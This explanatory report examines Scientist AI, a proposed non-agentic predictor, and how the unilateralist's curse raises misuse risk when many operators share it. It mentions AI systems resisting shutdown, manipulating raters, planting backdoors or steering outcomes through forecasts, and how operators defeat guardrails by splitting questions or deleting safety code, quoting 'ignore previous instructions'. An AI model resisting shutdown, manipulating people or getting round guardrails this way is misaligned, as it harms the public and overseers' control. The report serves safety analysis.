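# The unilateralist's curse when many operators share one powerful AI predictor

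## What is a non-agentic AI predictor, and who are its operators?

A non-agentic AI predictor is an AI system that answers questions about the world with probabilities and explanations, takes no actions, and has no goals of its own. The best-known design is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Bengio started a nonprofit research organisation, LawZero, to develop it, as he explains in *Introducing LawZero*. The design is mainly meant to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers and operators did not intend. If the design works, the system has no ends to pursue, but people can still use its answers for their own ends, some of which will be harmful. The danger depends partly on how many people can decide how to use the answers, and on a problem in group decisions called the unilateralist's curse.

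### Agents and predictors

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out the Scientist AI plan, defines an agent as something that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours moves that lead to a win.

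Scientist AI's designers argue that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances, and preferences about what happens before humans could lose control of it in the ways they fear, so removing any one of these would prevent most such cases. They want Scientist AI to be as intelligent as possible, but they limit its affordances to returning probabilities and try to train it to have no preferences about what happens.

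A user gives the predictor a statement y and some context x, and it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The predictor can also return the intermediate claims it used to reach its estimate. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

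A chatbot's underlying language model also computes probabilities, but they measure how likely a piece of text is to continue in a certain way. If many more people wrote online that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on their writing would assign a higher probability to "flat" as a continuation. LawZero wants its predictor to treat that writing as evidence about the people who wrote it, and to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat.

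No finished Scientist AI exists. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the work as under way, with LawZero testing each component at increasing scale. Whether training can produce a very capable system with no goals is a separate question. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument that it can, under stated assumptions. This report assumes for now that it can.

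### Where the goal comes from

A medical researcher has three candidate drugs for a lung disease. She asks the predictor, for each drug, how probable it is that a patient breathes better after a year, and how probable it is that the patient suffers serious liver damage. This is close to a use the designers have in mind: Fornasiere and colleagues list the question of whether a drug will treat a pulmonary disease among those they would like to put to the system. Say the predictor returns these six numbers, which are purely illustrative:

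| Drug | Patient breathes better after a year | Serious liver damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.01 |

A doctor who wants as many patients as possible to breathe better reads the predictor's table and picks drug A. A colleague whose patients already have weak livers reads the same table and picks B. A company that mainly wants to avoid a scandal during the trial picks C. Someone who wanted to injure a patient would pick A, for its 0.20 probability of harm.

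The predictor did the same thing for all four of them. The table has no column for "best" because which drug is best depends on what the person choosing wants. The researcher's goal affected which outcomes she asked about (she could have asked about price) and how she chose between the answers. She might try to skip the second step by asking for the probability that "drug A is the best choice". But then she has to explain what she means by "best" or let the predictor guess, and either way the predictor is applying her standard.

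LawZero acknowledges that its training method produces "neither sycophant nor schemer, but it does not thereby produce a saint". The predictor can estimate how likely an action is to violate a moral principle, but that principle has no influence on its other answers. The designers consider this an advantage because a system with no stake in the outcome has no incentive to distort its estimates.

### Ask, act, report, ask again

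So far the predictor has only given advice, once. Now suppose the researcher gives drug A to two hundred patients, finds that fewer of them improve than she hoped, includes this result in her next question and asks about a different dose. She is doing ordinary medical research with an unusually good adviser. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a goal G, and write down the history so far, h.
2. For each available action a, ask the predictor for Q(G | h, a), the probability that G comes about given the history and that action.
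3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add to h what you did and what happened next, and return to step 2.

Only the first step needs a person. A program can then draw up candidate actions (perhaps with the help of an ordinary language model), send the questions, place the orders or send the emails, and log the results. The code around a predictor that sends it questions and acts on its answers, or releases them, is called a scaffold. Together, the operator's goal, the scaffold and the predictor form a system that observes, acts and pursues a goal, so it is an agent by the definition above.

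This agent's intelligence comes from the predictor, its goal from the operator, and its affordances from whatever the scaffold can access, such as a bank account, a laboratory robot or a mailing list. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a system needs some persistent state to maintain a goal over time, and the predictor has none. But the scaffold can provide that state by attaching the log h and the text of G to every question.

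The same paper describes planning as reasoning "aimed at predicting which sequence of actions will be most successful". If that is right, someone with an excellent predictor already has most of an excellent planner. But the four steps above are crude. Scoring one action at a time requires assuming something about what the operator will do afterwards, and scoring whole plans means sorting through a very large number of them. An AI system trained from the start to act might well be quicker. Still, LawZero takes the approach seriously enough that Bengio names designing safe AI agents on top of the predictor as one of his eventual aims.

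The designers also warn in the 2025 paper that bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an "unguarded agent" by asking it what to do to achieve some goal, such as building a new weapon, and continually telling it the result of each action. They add that a user could do this by accident. A hospital that connects the predictor's answers directly to its drug-ordering system has built an agent, even if no one there thinks of it that way.

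This kind of agent differs from one whose goals emerged in training because its goal is written in the scaffold, where an inspector could read it. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor's learned parameters to contain no agency, and any agency to sit in explicit code or in human hands, where people can audit it. In LawZero's own design, the scaffold also contains a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted increase in harm is too large. These features are useful when the inspector and the author of the scaffold have the same interests, but they help much less when an operator writes a private scaffold, because only that operator can read the goal and can choose to leave the guardrail out.

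### Who counts as an operator

An operator is a person or organisation that can decide alone what to use the AI system for. Because operators must be able to decide alone, their number can be very different from the number of users, accounts or running copies, which are the figures a company would normally report.

Suppose a pharmaceutical firm has a thousand employees who use the predictor every day, but a committee decides which projects may use it, and nobody is allowed to act on its answers outside an approved project. These employees are closer to one operator than to a thousand, because a project the committee rejects does not happen, however many of them wanted it. They are not exactly one operator, because employees can sometimes get around the committee. An employee who can use the predictor without approval and act on its answers alone counts as another operator.

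The number of accounts and the number of copies of the predictor are both poor guides to the number of operators. One person with fifty accounts is one operator, while five scientists who share a login but each have a laboratory and a budget are five. A company that runs ten thousand copies in a data centre under one management is also one operator. If it instead publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model), everyone with the hardware and skill to use them becomes an operator.

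The number of operators can also depend on the use. Suppose a provider lets its customers ask anything about approved medicines but reliably blocks every question about toxins. Each customer is then an operator for ranking medicines but not for using the predictor to make toxins, because the provider has already made that decision for all of them. If the block sometimes fails, the customers who can get around it are operators for making toxins too.

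### The unilateralist's curse

The number of independent decisions matters because of the problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). The problem arises when any one member of a group can bring about an outcome whatever the others want, and each member judges independently whether that outcome would be good. The member with the most favourable estimate then decides for everyone, so the group goes ahead too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

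"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of European rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two sent from England. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", and that they would provide a touch of home and some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Anyone else who had considered importing rabbits and decided against it was right, but their restraint did not prevent the damage.

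Austin seems to have meant no harm. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone acts for the common good, and the trouble comes entirely from honest errors of judgement. Real operators of a powerful predictor would also include careless and malicious people, whom the model leaves out.

Another example in the same paper shows why the number of separate decisions matters, rather than the number of people. Each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, one decides in favour, and the temperature drops. The relevant number is twenty, one for each nation's decision, even though the nations' combined population is enormous.

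The number of decisions can also fall while the number of people stays the same. If the twenty nations agreed to abide by a majority vote, there would be one decision. Bostrom and colleagues observe that even an arbitrary rule would do, such as letting the tallest person able to act decide for the whole group. The tallest person may choose badly, but the rule would remove the extra push towards action that comes from having many people who can each go ahead. The approval committee at the pharmaceutical firm has the same effect. It can make mistakes, but one enthusiast in the research department can no longer commit the whole firm. National law has this effect only within a country's borders. Where each country sets its own rules, the number of deciders is the number of governments, and the most permissive government takes the place of the most optimistic individual.

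A predictor with many operators can create this kind of situation because each operator can run the loop of asking, acting and reporting without anyone's permission. If one of them uses it to do something irreversible, the others' restraint does not help. In a CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said that he turned to safety research because a capable AI can be put to terrible ends, which may be those of its users or of the system itself. Scientist AI is an attempt to make sure that the AI has no such goals, but its operators will still have their own. How much safety does removing the AI's goals provide when many people can supply theirs?

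## Which risks does non-agentic design claim to remove?

The designers of Scientist AI claim that their method makes it very unlikely that training will produce a predictor with hidden goals that gives misleading answers to advance them. They do not claim to have solved misuse. Their argument ends in a theorem about a predictor running behind a guardrail, and an operator with a private scaffold can leave the guardrail out.

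### Why understanding should be safer than acting

In the recorded talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) split the problem into capability and intention, both of which an AI system needs to harm people deliberately. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop AI systems from becoming more capable, so he looked for a way to remove the intention.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted intentions to current AI training methods. A language model first learns to continue text written by people, and people want things, including to stay alive. Developers then reward it for answers that human raters like, so it learns to try to influence the raters. Planning ability makes this worse, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running. A capable agent therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

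A system that only explains the world has no goal that staying switched on would help it achieve, though it can still model people who have goals. Bengio compared today's models to actors, who imitate people or try to please them, and said he would rather train a psychologist. If a job applicant said "I agree with you", a psychologist would consider whether the applicant meant it or just wanted the job.

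The 2025 paper also argues that more computing power should make the predictor more trustworthy, even though it makes agents more dangerous by helping them find loopholes in their instructions. The predictor's training has a single best solution, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. More computing power should bring the predictor closer to that solution.

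### Three intended uses

Bengio and colleagues want people to use Scientist AI in three ways:

- To speed up science. The system weighs competing theories by how well they explain the data, and a companion program proposes the experiments that would best tell them apart. People run the experiments and add the results to the data.
- To guard agents built by others. The predictor checks each action an agent proposes, and the guardrail can block it. In his talk, Bengio compared the agent to a prisoner and the predictor to the guard who holds the keys. The prisoner may be deceptive, but the guard must not be, and the guard only has to be good at predicting.
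- To help build more capable AI. Bengio worries that deceptive agents doing this work might plant back doors in their successors.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The 2026 paper gives the formal safety case. Its central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing in the training process may reward, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers.

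Suppose a newspaper publishes the predictor's estimates of the probability that a bank will fail this month. A high estimate could start a run that makes the bank fail. If the developers compared versions of the predictor by how often their published forecasts came true, they might keep a version that frightens depositors, and so select for manipulation without meaning to. Consequence-invariant training prevents this because the developers fix the data in advance and score each version only on those data. If the bank fails, they can add that fact to a larger data set for a later training run, as an ordinary observation.

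The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, someone can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper publishes a figure of 0.9. The requirement only forbids choosing between predictors based on what happens after they answer.

In the mathematical version, if the labels of futures that looked equally likely beforehand are swapped, the training process must treat the swapped case exactly like the original. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where the published forecast of the next step changes the odds of that step. In principle, a predictor could herd the marker to +5 by publishing suitable forecasts. A predictor that treats left and right alike cannot do this, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still herd the marker to zero,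 since zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the requirement is hard to check from outside and that they have not settled exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain-language one.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Training involves chance. The same method and data can produce different predictors, depending on random starting values and the order of the examples. So the authors ask how often the result will be dangerous. They fix a harmful event H, which the designers describe in ordinary language (an epidemic from an engineered virus, say). They call a predictor dangerous if running it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering any question. Their theorem is:

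chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell measures how common dangerous predictors are before training starts. All the predictors that random starting values could produce are sorted into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

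If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound is the product of the two factors. The values are made up because, according to the paper, neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

The proof uses the fact that every trained predictor falls into some band. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times its initial value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it has the same bound. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

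The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many wrong answers that fit together. Its example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. If harming 100 healthy users takes 100 bad messages to each, the guardrail has to misjudge 10,000 messages. If one predictor in a hundred makes each error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

The paper gives this number only to convey a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Real errors would often occur together. A predictor with one mistaken belief about how lonely people respond to flattery might misjudge thousands of the messages at once, and such predictors could be far more common than the calculation suggests. The paper replies that a mistake of this kind would clash with the predictor's other answers, and that training penalises such clashes.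 It expects this to keep dangerous predictors rare, but does not show it for any particular harm.

The argument about C_bad rests on consequence-invariant training. If training doesn't reward a predictor for letting harm through, it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. It might still favour them by accident if they share some feature that it does reward. The theorem requires only that this accidental effect have a limit, and the paper gives reasons to expect a low one.

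One proposed test of the claim about R_shell is to train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

### A limit on each answer and a limit on the total

To apply the guardrail to an answer, the scaffold gets the predictor's estimates of the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and subtracts the second from the first. If the difference is at least a threshold, α (alpha), the scaffold withholds the answer.

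For example, an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, and so does an answer that raises it from 10 percent to 25 percent, because the odds triple in both cases. The rule therefore reacts to small risks that grow quickly, which is useful when H is a catastrophe.

With α at 0.01, the guardrail blocks both of those answers. But if an operator asks 10,000 questions and each answer adds only 0.001, a tenth of the limit, the guardrail releases all of them. If every answer builds on the earlier ones, the additions sum to 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a risk of one in a million to about 2 percent.

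The result depends on the answers being steps in the same plan. If they were 10,000 unrelated chances of disaster, each adding a thousandth of the original risk, the total would reach only about 11 in a million. But someone working on a long project asks questions that build on each other, and someone trying to get around a guardrail can split one alarming question into many that look harmless.

The 2026 paper has a second threshold, A_safe, which limits how much the log-odds of H can rise over the whole deployment, compared with answering nothing. The paper's definition of a dangerous predictor uses the same limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that passing the test on every answer does not guarantee staying under A_safe, even for a predictor with ideal probabilities. Someone must therefore check the total rise for each deployment or assume that it is low enough.

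One proposed solution is to divide the budget, A_safe, equally among the answers. If A_safe is 1.1 and the operator expects to release 10,000 answers, each may add up to 0.00011. The proposal leaves more flexible schemes to future work.

Someone also has to keep track of the budget. A single provider that sees every question can do this, but nine operators with separate deployments cannot unless they share their records. If each operator triples the odds of the same harm by adding steps to the same plan, the odds rise by a factor of 3^9, or nearly 20,000. A one-in-a-million risk again becomes a risk of about 2 percent, although every deployment has stayed within its own limit.

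The guardrail compares releasing an answer with staying silent. If a user could easily get the answer elsewhere, withholding it makes little difference, so the guardrail lets it through. If ten providers each expect the other nine to answer, all ten will release it, even if withholding it together would have prevented the harm. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe option, which may be false when a doctor needs a dose in an emergency. According to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis.

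### What the theorem does not cover

The 2026 paper is explicit about its limits:

| Source of harm | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| A predictor whose errors combine to let a serious harm past the guardrail | Yes, under the assumptions above |
| Honest, uncoordinated mistakes from too little data or computing power | No |
| People who deliberately put an honest predictor to harmful use | No |
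| Agents built on top of the predictor | No |
| Several predictors interacting | No |
| Questions or documents written to trick the system | No |
| Training data or starting assumptions chosen to produce a harmful predictor | No |

LawZero's announcement for general readers, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or agentic systems built on the predictor.

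In 2025, Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, had already discussed misuse. Besides the unguarded agent, they worried that users might ask for help with a biological weapon or with propaganda tailored to each voter. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers for unacceptable risk, protecting the system with security measures, and using laws and treaties to govern how people use it. They stress that technical solutions alone will not be enough.

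The design might make a guardrail harder to fool. The training data and the documents the system reads later both present a sentence such as "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, so the predictor should treat it as evidence about the writer rather than as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection but leave the details to future work.

### An operator without the guardrail

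Suppose LawZero's training produces a predictor with the ideal probabilities, and its guardrail keeps the total risk below A_safe. By the paper's definition, this predictor is not dangerous. An operator then gets hold of it, writes a private scaffold with no guardrail, and asks which of several poisons would kill the most people in a railway station. The predictor returns accurate estimates. The theorem is still true, but it applies to the predictor with a guardrail, which this operator is not using. Bengio and colleagues say that they do not intend to release the bare predictor, because people could misuse it.

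An operator who wants H to happen can even use the guardrail's calculation for that purpose, by asking how much each action would raise the probability of H and choosing the action that raises it most.

LawZero says in its announcement that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That is a fair summary of the argument about hidden goals, because a predictor has to be wrong in many coordinated ways to deceive people. But more accurate estimates also help an operator who wants to cause harm, so there is a trade-off for misuse.

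In the bank example, suppose that if the newspaper publishes an estimate of 2 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 2 percent. If it publishes 90 percent, depositors panic and the chance is 90 percent. Either forecast is accurate once published. LawZero's design requires the scaffold to choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with less risk of harm. But an operator who has bet against the bank can write a scaffold that publishes 90 percent. The operator would then be using the predictor to make the bank fail, even though the predictor has no stake in the failure and its forecast is accurate.

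If the model is open-weight, an operator needs very little skill to remove the protection. Bengio said in his talk that people can simply delete the lines of code containing such a model's safety conditions. He also warned that very intelligent machines could be dangerous "in the wrong hands" even if humans never lose control of them.

Misuse can also bring back the loss of control that the design was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could happen if someone builds an unguarded agent on Scientist AI. Even if the predictor inside it had exactly the properties that LawZero wants, the agent could resist people who tried to stop it, because staying switched on would help it reach its operator's goal.

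## How does the unilateralist's curse grow with the number of people deciding?

The unilateralist's curse can cause harm even without a malicious operator, such as one who deletes the guardrail to build a weapon. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a small model, also found in their 2013 working paper, in which the chance of a harmful mistake rises towards certainty as more well-meaning people become able to act alone.

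### Honest people with wrong estimates

The paper opens with a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences against such a virus, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

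The model needs three assumptions:

1. N people can each go ahead alone. If anyone does, everybody lives with the outcome, whose true value is V*. In the cases that matter here V* is negative, so the world would be better off if nobody acted.
2. Nobody can observe V*. Each person has an estimate, V* + d, where d is that person's error. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.
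3. Each person goes ahead if their own estimate is above zero.

A person makes the harmful mistake when the error is large enough to lift a negative value above zero, which means d is greater than −V*. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

Nothing happens only if all N people avoid the mistake, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^N. So the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

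Now suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1. The harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it, so publishing is a clear mistake but an understandable one. In this case p is 0.159, so a scientist working alone decides correctly about five times in six. The table applies the formula to larger groups and to proposals two and three times as harmful.

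| People able to act (N) | Chance someone acts, V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The last column is probably the most relevant to a widely available technology. Only about one person in 740 would think such a bad proposal was a good idea. A committee of ten would almost never go ahead with it, but if a thousand people can each act alone, someone probably will. While N times p is small, it is close to the chance that someone acts, so ten times as many people means roughly ten times the risk. The growth slows once there are enough people that someone is already likely to act.

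The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by the chance that someone causes it, also grows. With five people, it peaks at about 0.6, for proposals with V* near −1. With a hundred people, it peaks at about 1.8, for proposals with V* near −2.

Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of a mistake approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and V* is so low that even the largest error wouldn't lead anyone to act. A general tendency to pessimism lowers p but doesn't remove the effect. As long as people can still make the mistake, a large enough group will almost certainly include someone who does.

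When a proposal is good, with V* at +1, a single person wrongly holds back 16 percent of the time, but all five members of a group do so only about once in ten thousand times. Adding people who can act alone makes the group nearly certain to carry out both good proposals and harmful ones.

Real people can make errors like those in the model. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. But he had acted on an estimate that he later revised, and he could not take back what he had said.

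### Auctions and juries

The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose ten companies bid for drilling rights worth $100 million to any of them, and each company's estimate is typically off by $20 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about $131 million. If every company bids what it thinks the rights are worth, the winner overpays by about $31 million on average. With twenty companies, it overpays by about $37 million.

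In both cases the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. The main difference is that a bidder wants a good purchase for itself, while a scientist in the HIV example is trying to serve the common good. A bidder that makes a mistake also loses its own money, whereas a scientist's mistake harms other people.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority verdict becomes more reliable as a jury grows, provided each member is more likely than not to be right and their errors are unrelated. For the five scientists with V* at −1, the chance of publication is 58 percent if any one of them can publish, and 3 percent if they follow a majority vote. With nine scientists, the chances are 79 percent and 0.7 percent. A larger group makes individual action more dangerous but a vote safer, because individual action depends on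 the highest estimate in the group and a vote depends on the median.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to offset the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

People can pool what they know. If the five scientists average their estimates and act on the average, the chance of wrongly publishing falls to about 1 percent. But the people involved may not know who the others are, and talking may take too much time or effort. Sometimes talking would itself spread the dangerous information they are deciding whether to reveal. People who have shared everything they know may also still disagree.

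Each person can also require a more favourable estimate before acting. Suppose one of four scientists estimates the value of publishing at +0.5. Her decision changes the outcome only if the other three decide against publishing. So she should work out what publishing is probably worth if three equally careful colleagues judged it less favourably, which will be less than +0.5. Sensible bidders make the same adjustment in auctions when they bid less than their own estimate.

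The paper calculates how high the threshold for acting should be when the true values of proposals also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person should act on any estimate above zero. Two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1. When V* is −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of the four publishes from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But when V* is +1, all four wrongly hold back about 6 percent of the time, which almost never happens with a threshold of zero.

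The right threshold for acting depends on N, the number of people deciding, so an operator who doesn't know how many others can use the same predictor doesn't know how cautious to be. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can calculate this threshold in practice, since the value of a real decision can rarely be reduced to a single number.

The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let someone else decide. If the tallest person always decides, the chance of wrongly publishing is 16 percent for a group of any size. Institutions can do better. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work. When people can't vote, each can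 try to imagine how a vote would go and act only if a majority would be in favour.

It isn't obvious who should get a vote. If only people able to act can vote, that excludes anyone who never learned how because they thought the project was a bad idea. If five countries can each cool the planet and one intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four may reasonably object to giving it a vote.

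### Would rational people fall for it?

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics but objects that the people in the model are irrational, because they act on their own estimates without considering what they could infer from other people's inaction. It argues that thoughtful altruists would behave differently.

Suppose fifteen researchers each get a private tip about whether publishing a result would be good, and each tip is right 75 percent of the time. Before the tips, publishing is equally likely to be good or bad. If everyone follows their tip and publishing is in fact bad, at least one of them publishes 99 percent of the time.

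A researcher with a favourable tip who knows that the other fourteen follow theirs should reason that her choice matters only if all of theirs were unfavourable. In that case her tip is almost certainly wrong, so she should stay silent. But if everybody reasons this way, she can no longer infer anything about the others' tips from their silence, and she should go back to trusting her own. The stable solution is for each researcher with a favourable tip to publish with a probability of about 15 percent.

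If they do this, someone publishes a bad result about 43 percent of the time, and nobody publishes a good one about 18 percent of the time. Adding more researchers barely changes these figures. So the claim that the risk approaches certainty as the group grows applies to people who don't adjust for the group's size. The post acknowledges that a majority vote is far better, and in this example it would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

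Bostrom and colleagues make much the same point in a footnote, using a green light that is right 75 percent of the time. The disagreement is mostly about whether real people make the adjustment.

### Experiments

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *It Only Takes One*, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some experiments asked elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges to respond to scenarios, and others were economic games with members of the public. The people who could force an event to happen shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

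People often forced the event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

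In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt one of the games as a computer simulation for a Santa Fe Institute course. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private tip with a strength from 51 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the tip is right. Each player also chooses how strong a tip for B must be before they insist on B.

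Baldava's formulas, fitted to the data from the original experiment, give an average bar of about 76 for players in a group of three and 77 in a group of forty. The best bar is about 75 for three players and 96 for forty. These are approximations by a third party, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap between 77 and 96 is wide. Players in small groups were about as cautious as they should have been, but players in larger groups were hardly more cautious. If all forty players used a bar of 77, they would wrongly open B in about 90 percent of the rounds in which the reward was in A, compared with about 5 percent if they used a bar of 97.

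People make a similar mistake in experiments on buying and selling. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* re-examines one that Holt and Sherman ran in 1994. A buyer offers a price for a company that is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. Only the seller knows the company's value, and the seller accepts any offer that covers it, so accepted offers tend to be for less valuable companies. When the company's value to the seller could be anything from 1.50 to 6.00, the best offer was 3.00. A buyer who ignored this would offer 3.56, and the real buyers offered even more.

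In another version, the value ranged only from 0.50 to 1.00. The best offer was 1.00, but a buyer who made the same mistake would offer 0.81, and real buyers offered even less. So ignoring what other people's choices reveal can make people too cautious or too bold, depending on the situation. In a unilateralist situation, it makes them too willing to act.

The rational-unilateralists post cites more encouraging evidence, including a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms bid very sensibly in US federal auctions. But a firm that bids often gets practice, and it loses its own money when it overbids. Someone deciding once whether to release a dangerous virus has neither the practice nor the financial incentive, and the experiments by Lewis and colleagues are closer to that decision.

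### When any one person can say no

The curse also works in reverse. If a good project needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic person decides. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can similarly block its resolutions, though they often do so for reasons of national interest.

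The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a proposal has a value of +1 and any of five people can block it, someone will wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. If twenty operators of a predictor required unanimous consent for every safety rule, a rule with a value of +1 would fail 97 percent of the time, even if every operator wanted the best for everyone. Giving each operator a veto over the others' projects would stop reckless projects, but also most of the useful ones.

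*A rationale for unanimity in committees* argues that requiring unanimity can help when members have a personal stake in how they vote, though it accepts that earlier theory and experiments found unanimity a poor way to combine what members know. Under majority rule, a member's vote often makes no difference, so members can leave the hard choice to others, whereas unanimity makes them share responsibility equally.

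### Useful mavericks

Many people we now admire acted alone against the judgement of their peers. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so in an imagined vote they would have decided against it.

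*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov to the list. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including group loyalty, punishment for dissent and the loss of funding or promotion, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would add to that pressure and slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also argue that Ellsberg's case looks different if the imagined vote includes the American public, many of whom might have wanted to see the documents. And if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have helped by pushing them the other way. The curse would then have been useful in Galileo's time but harmful now, when scientists win prizes for being original and first.

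The 2013 paper also considers whether past gambles succeeded by luck. A gambler can win a foolish bet. Winning many independent foolish bets in a row would be surprising, but these bets may not have been independent. If science and innovation turned out well overall, everyone who gambled on them won together, so their success is weak evidence that the gamble was wise.

These replies lead to different advice. If past mavericks were lucky, people should be more cautious from now on. If the curse was offsetting too much conformity, removing it while the conformity remains could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

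The historical objection is weakest for harms that nobody can undo. People can later correct a bad scientific theory and most failed inventions. The "mostly good" post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where particular caution makes sense, but argues that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor part of the problem. In the comments, one reader replied that some inventions could now "end the whole game", and another that people in every age could have said something similar.

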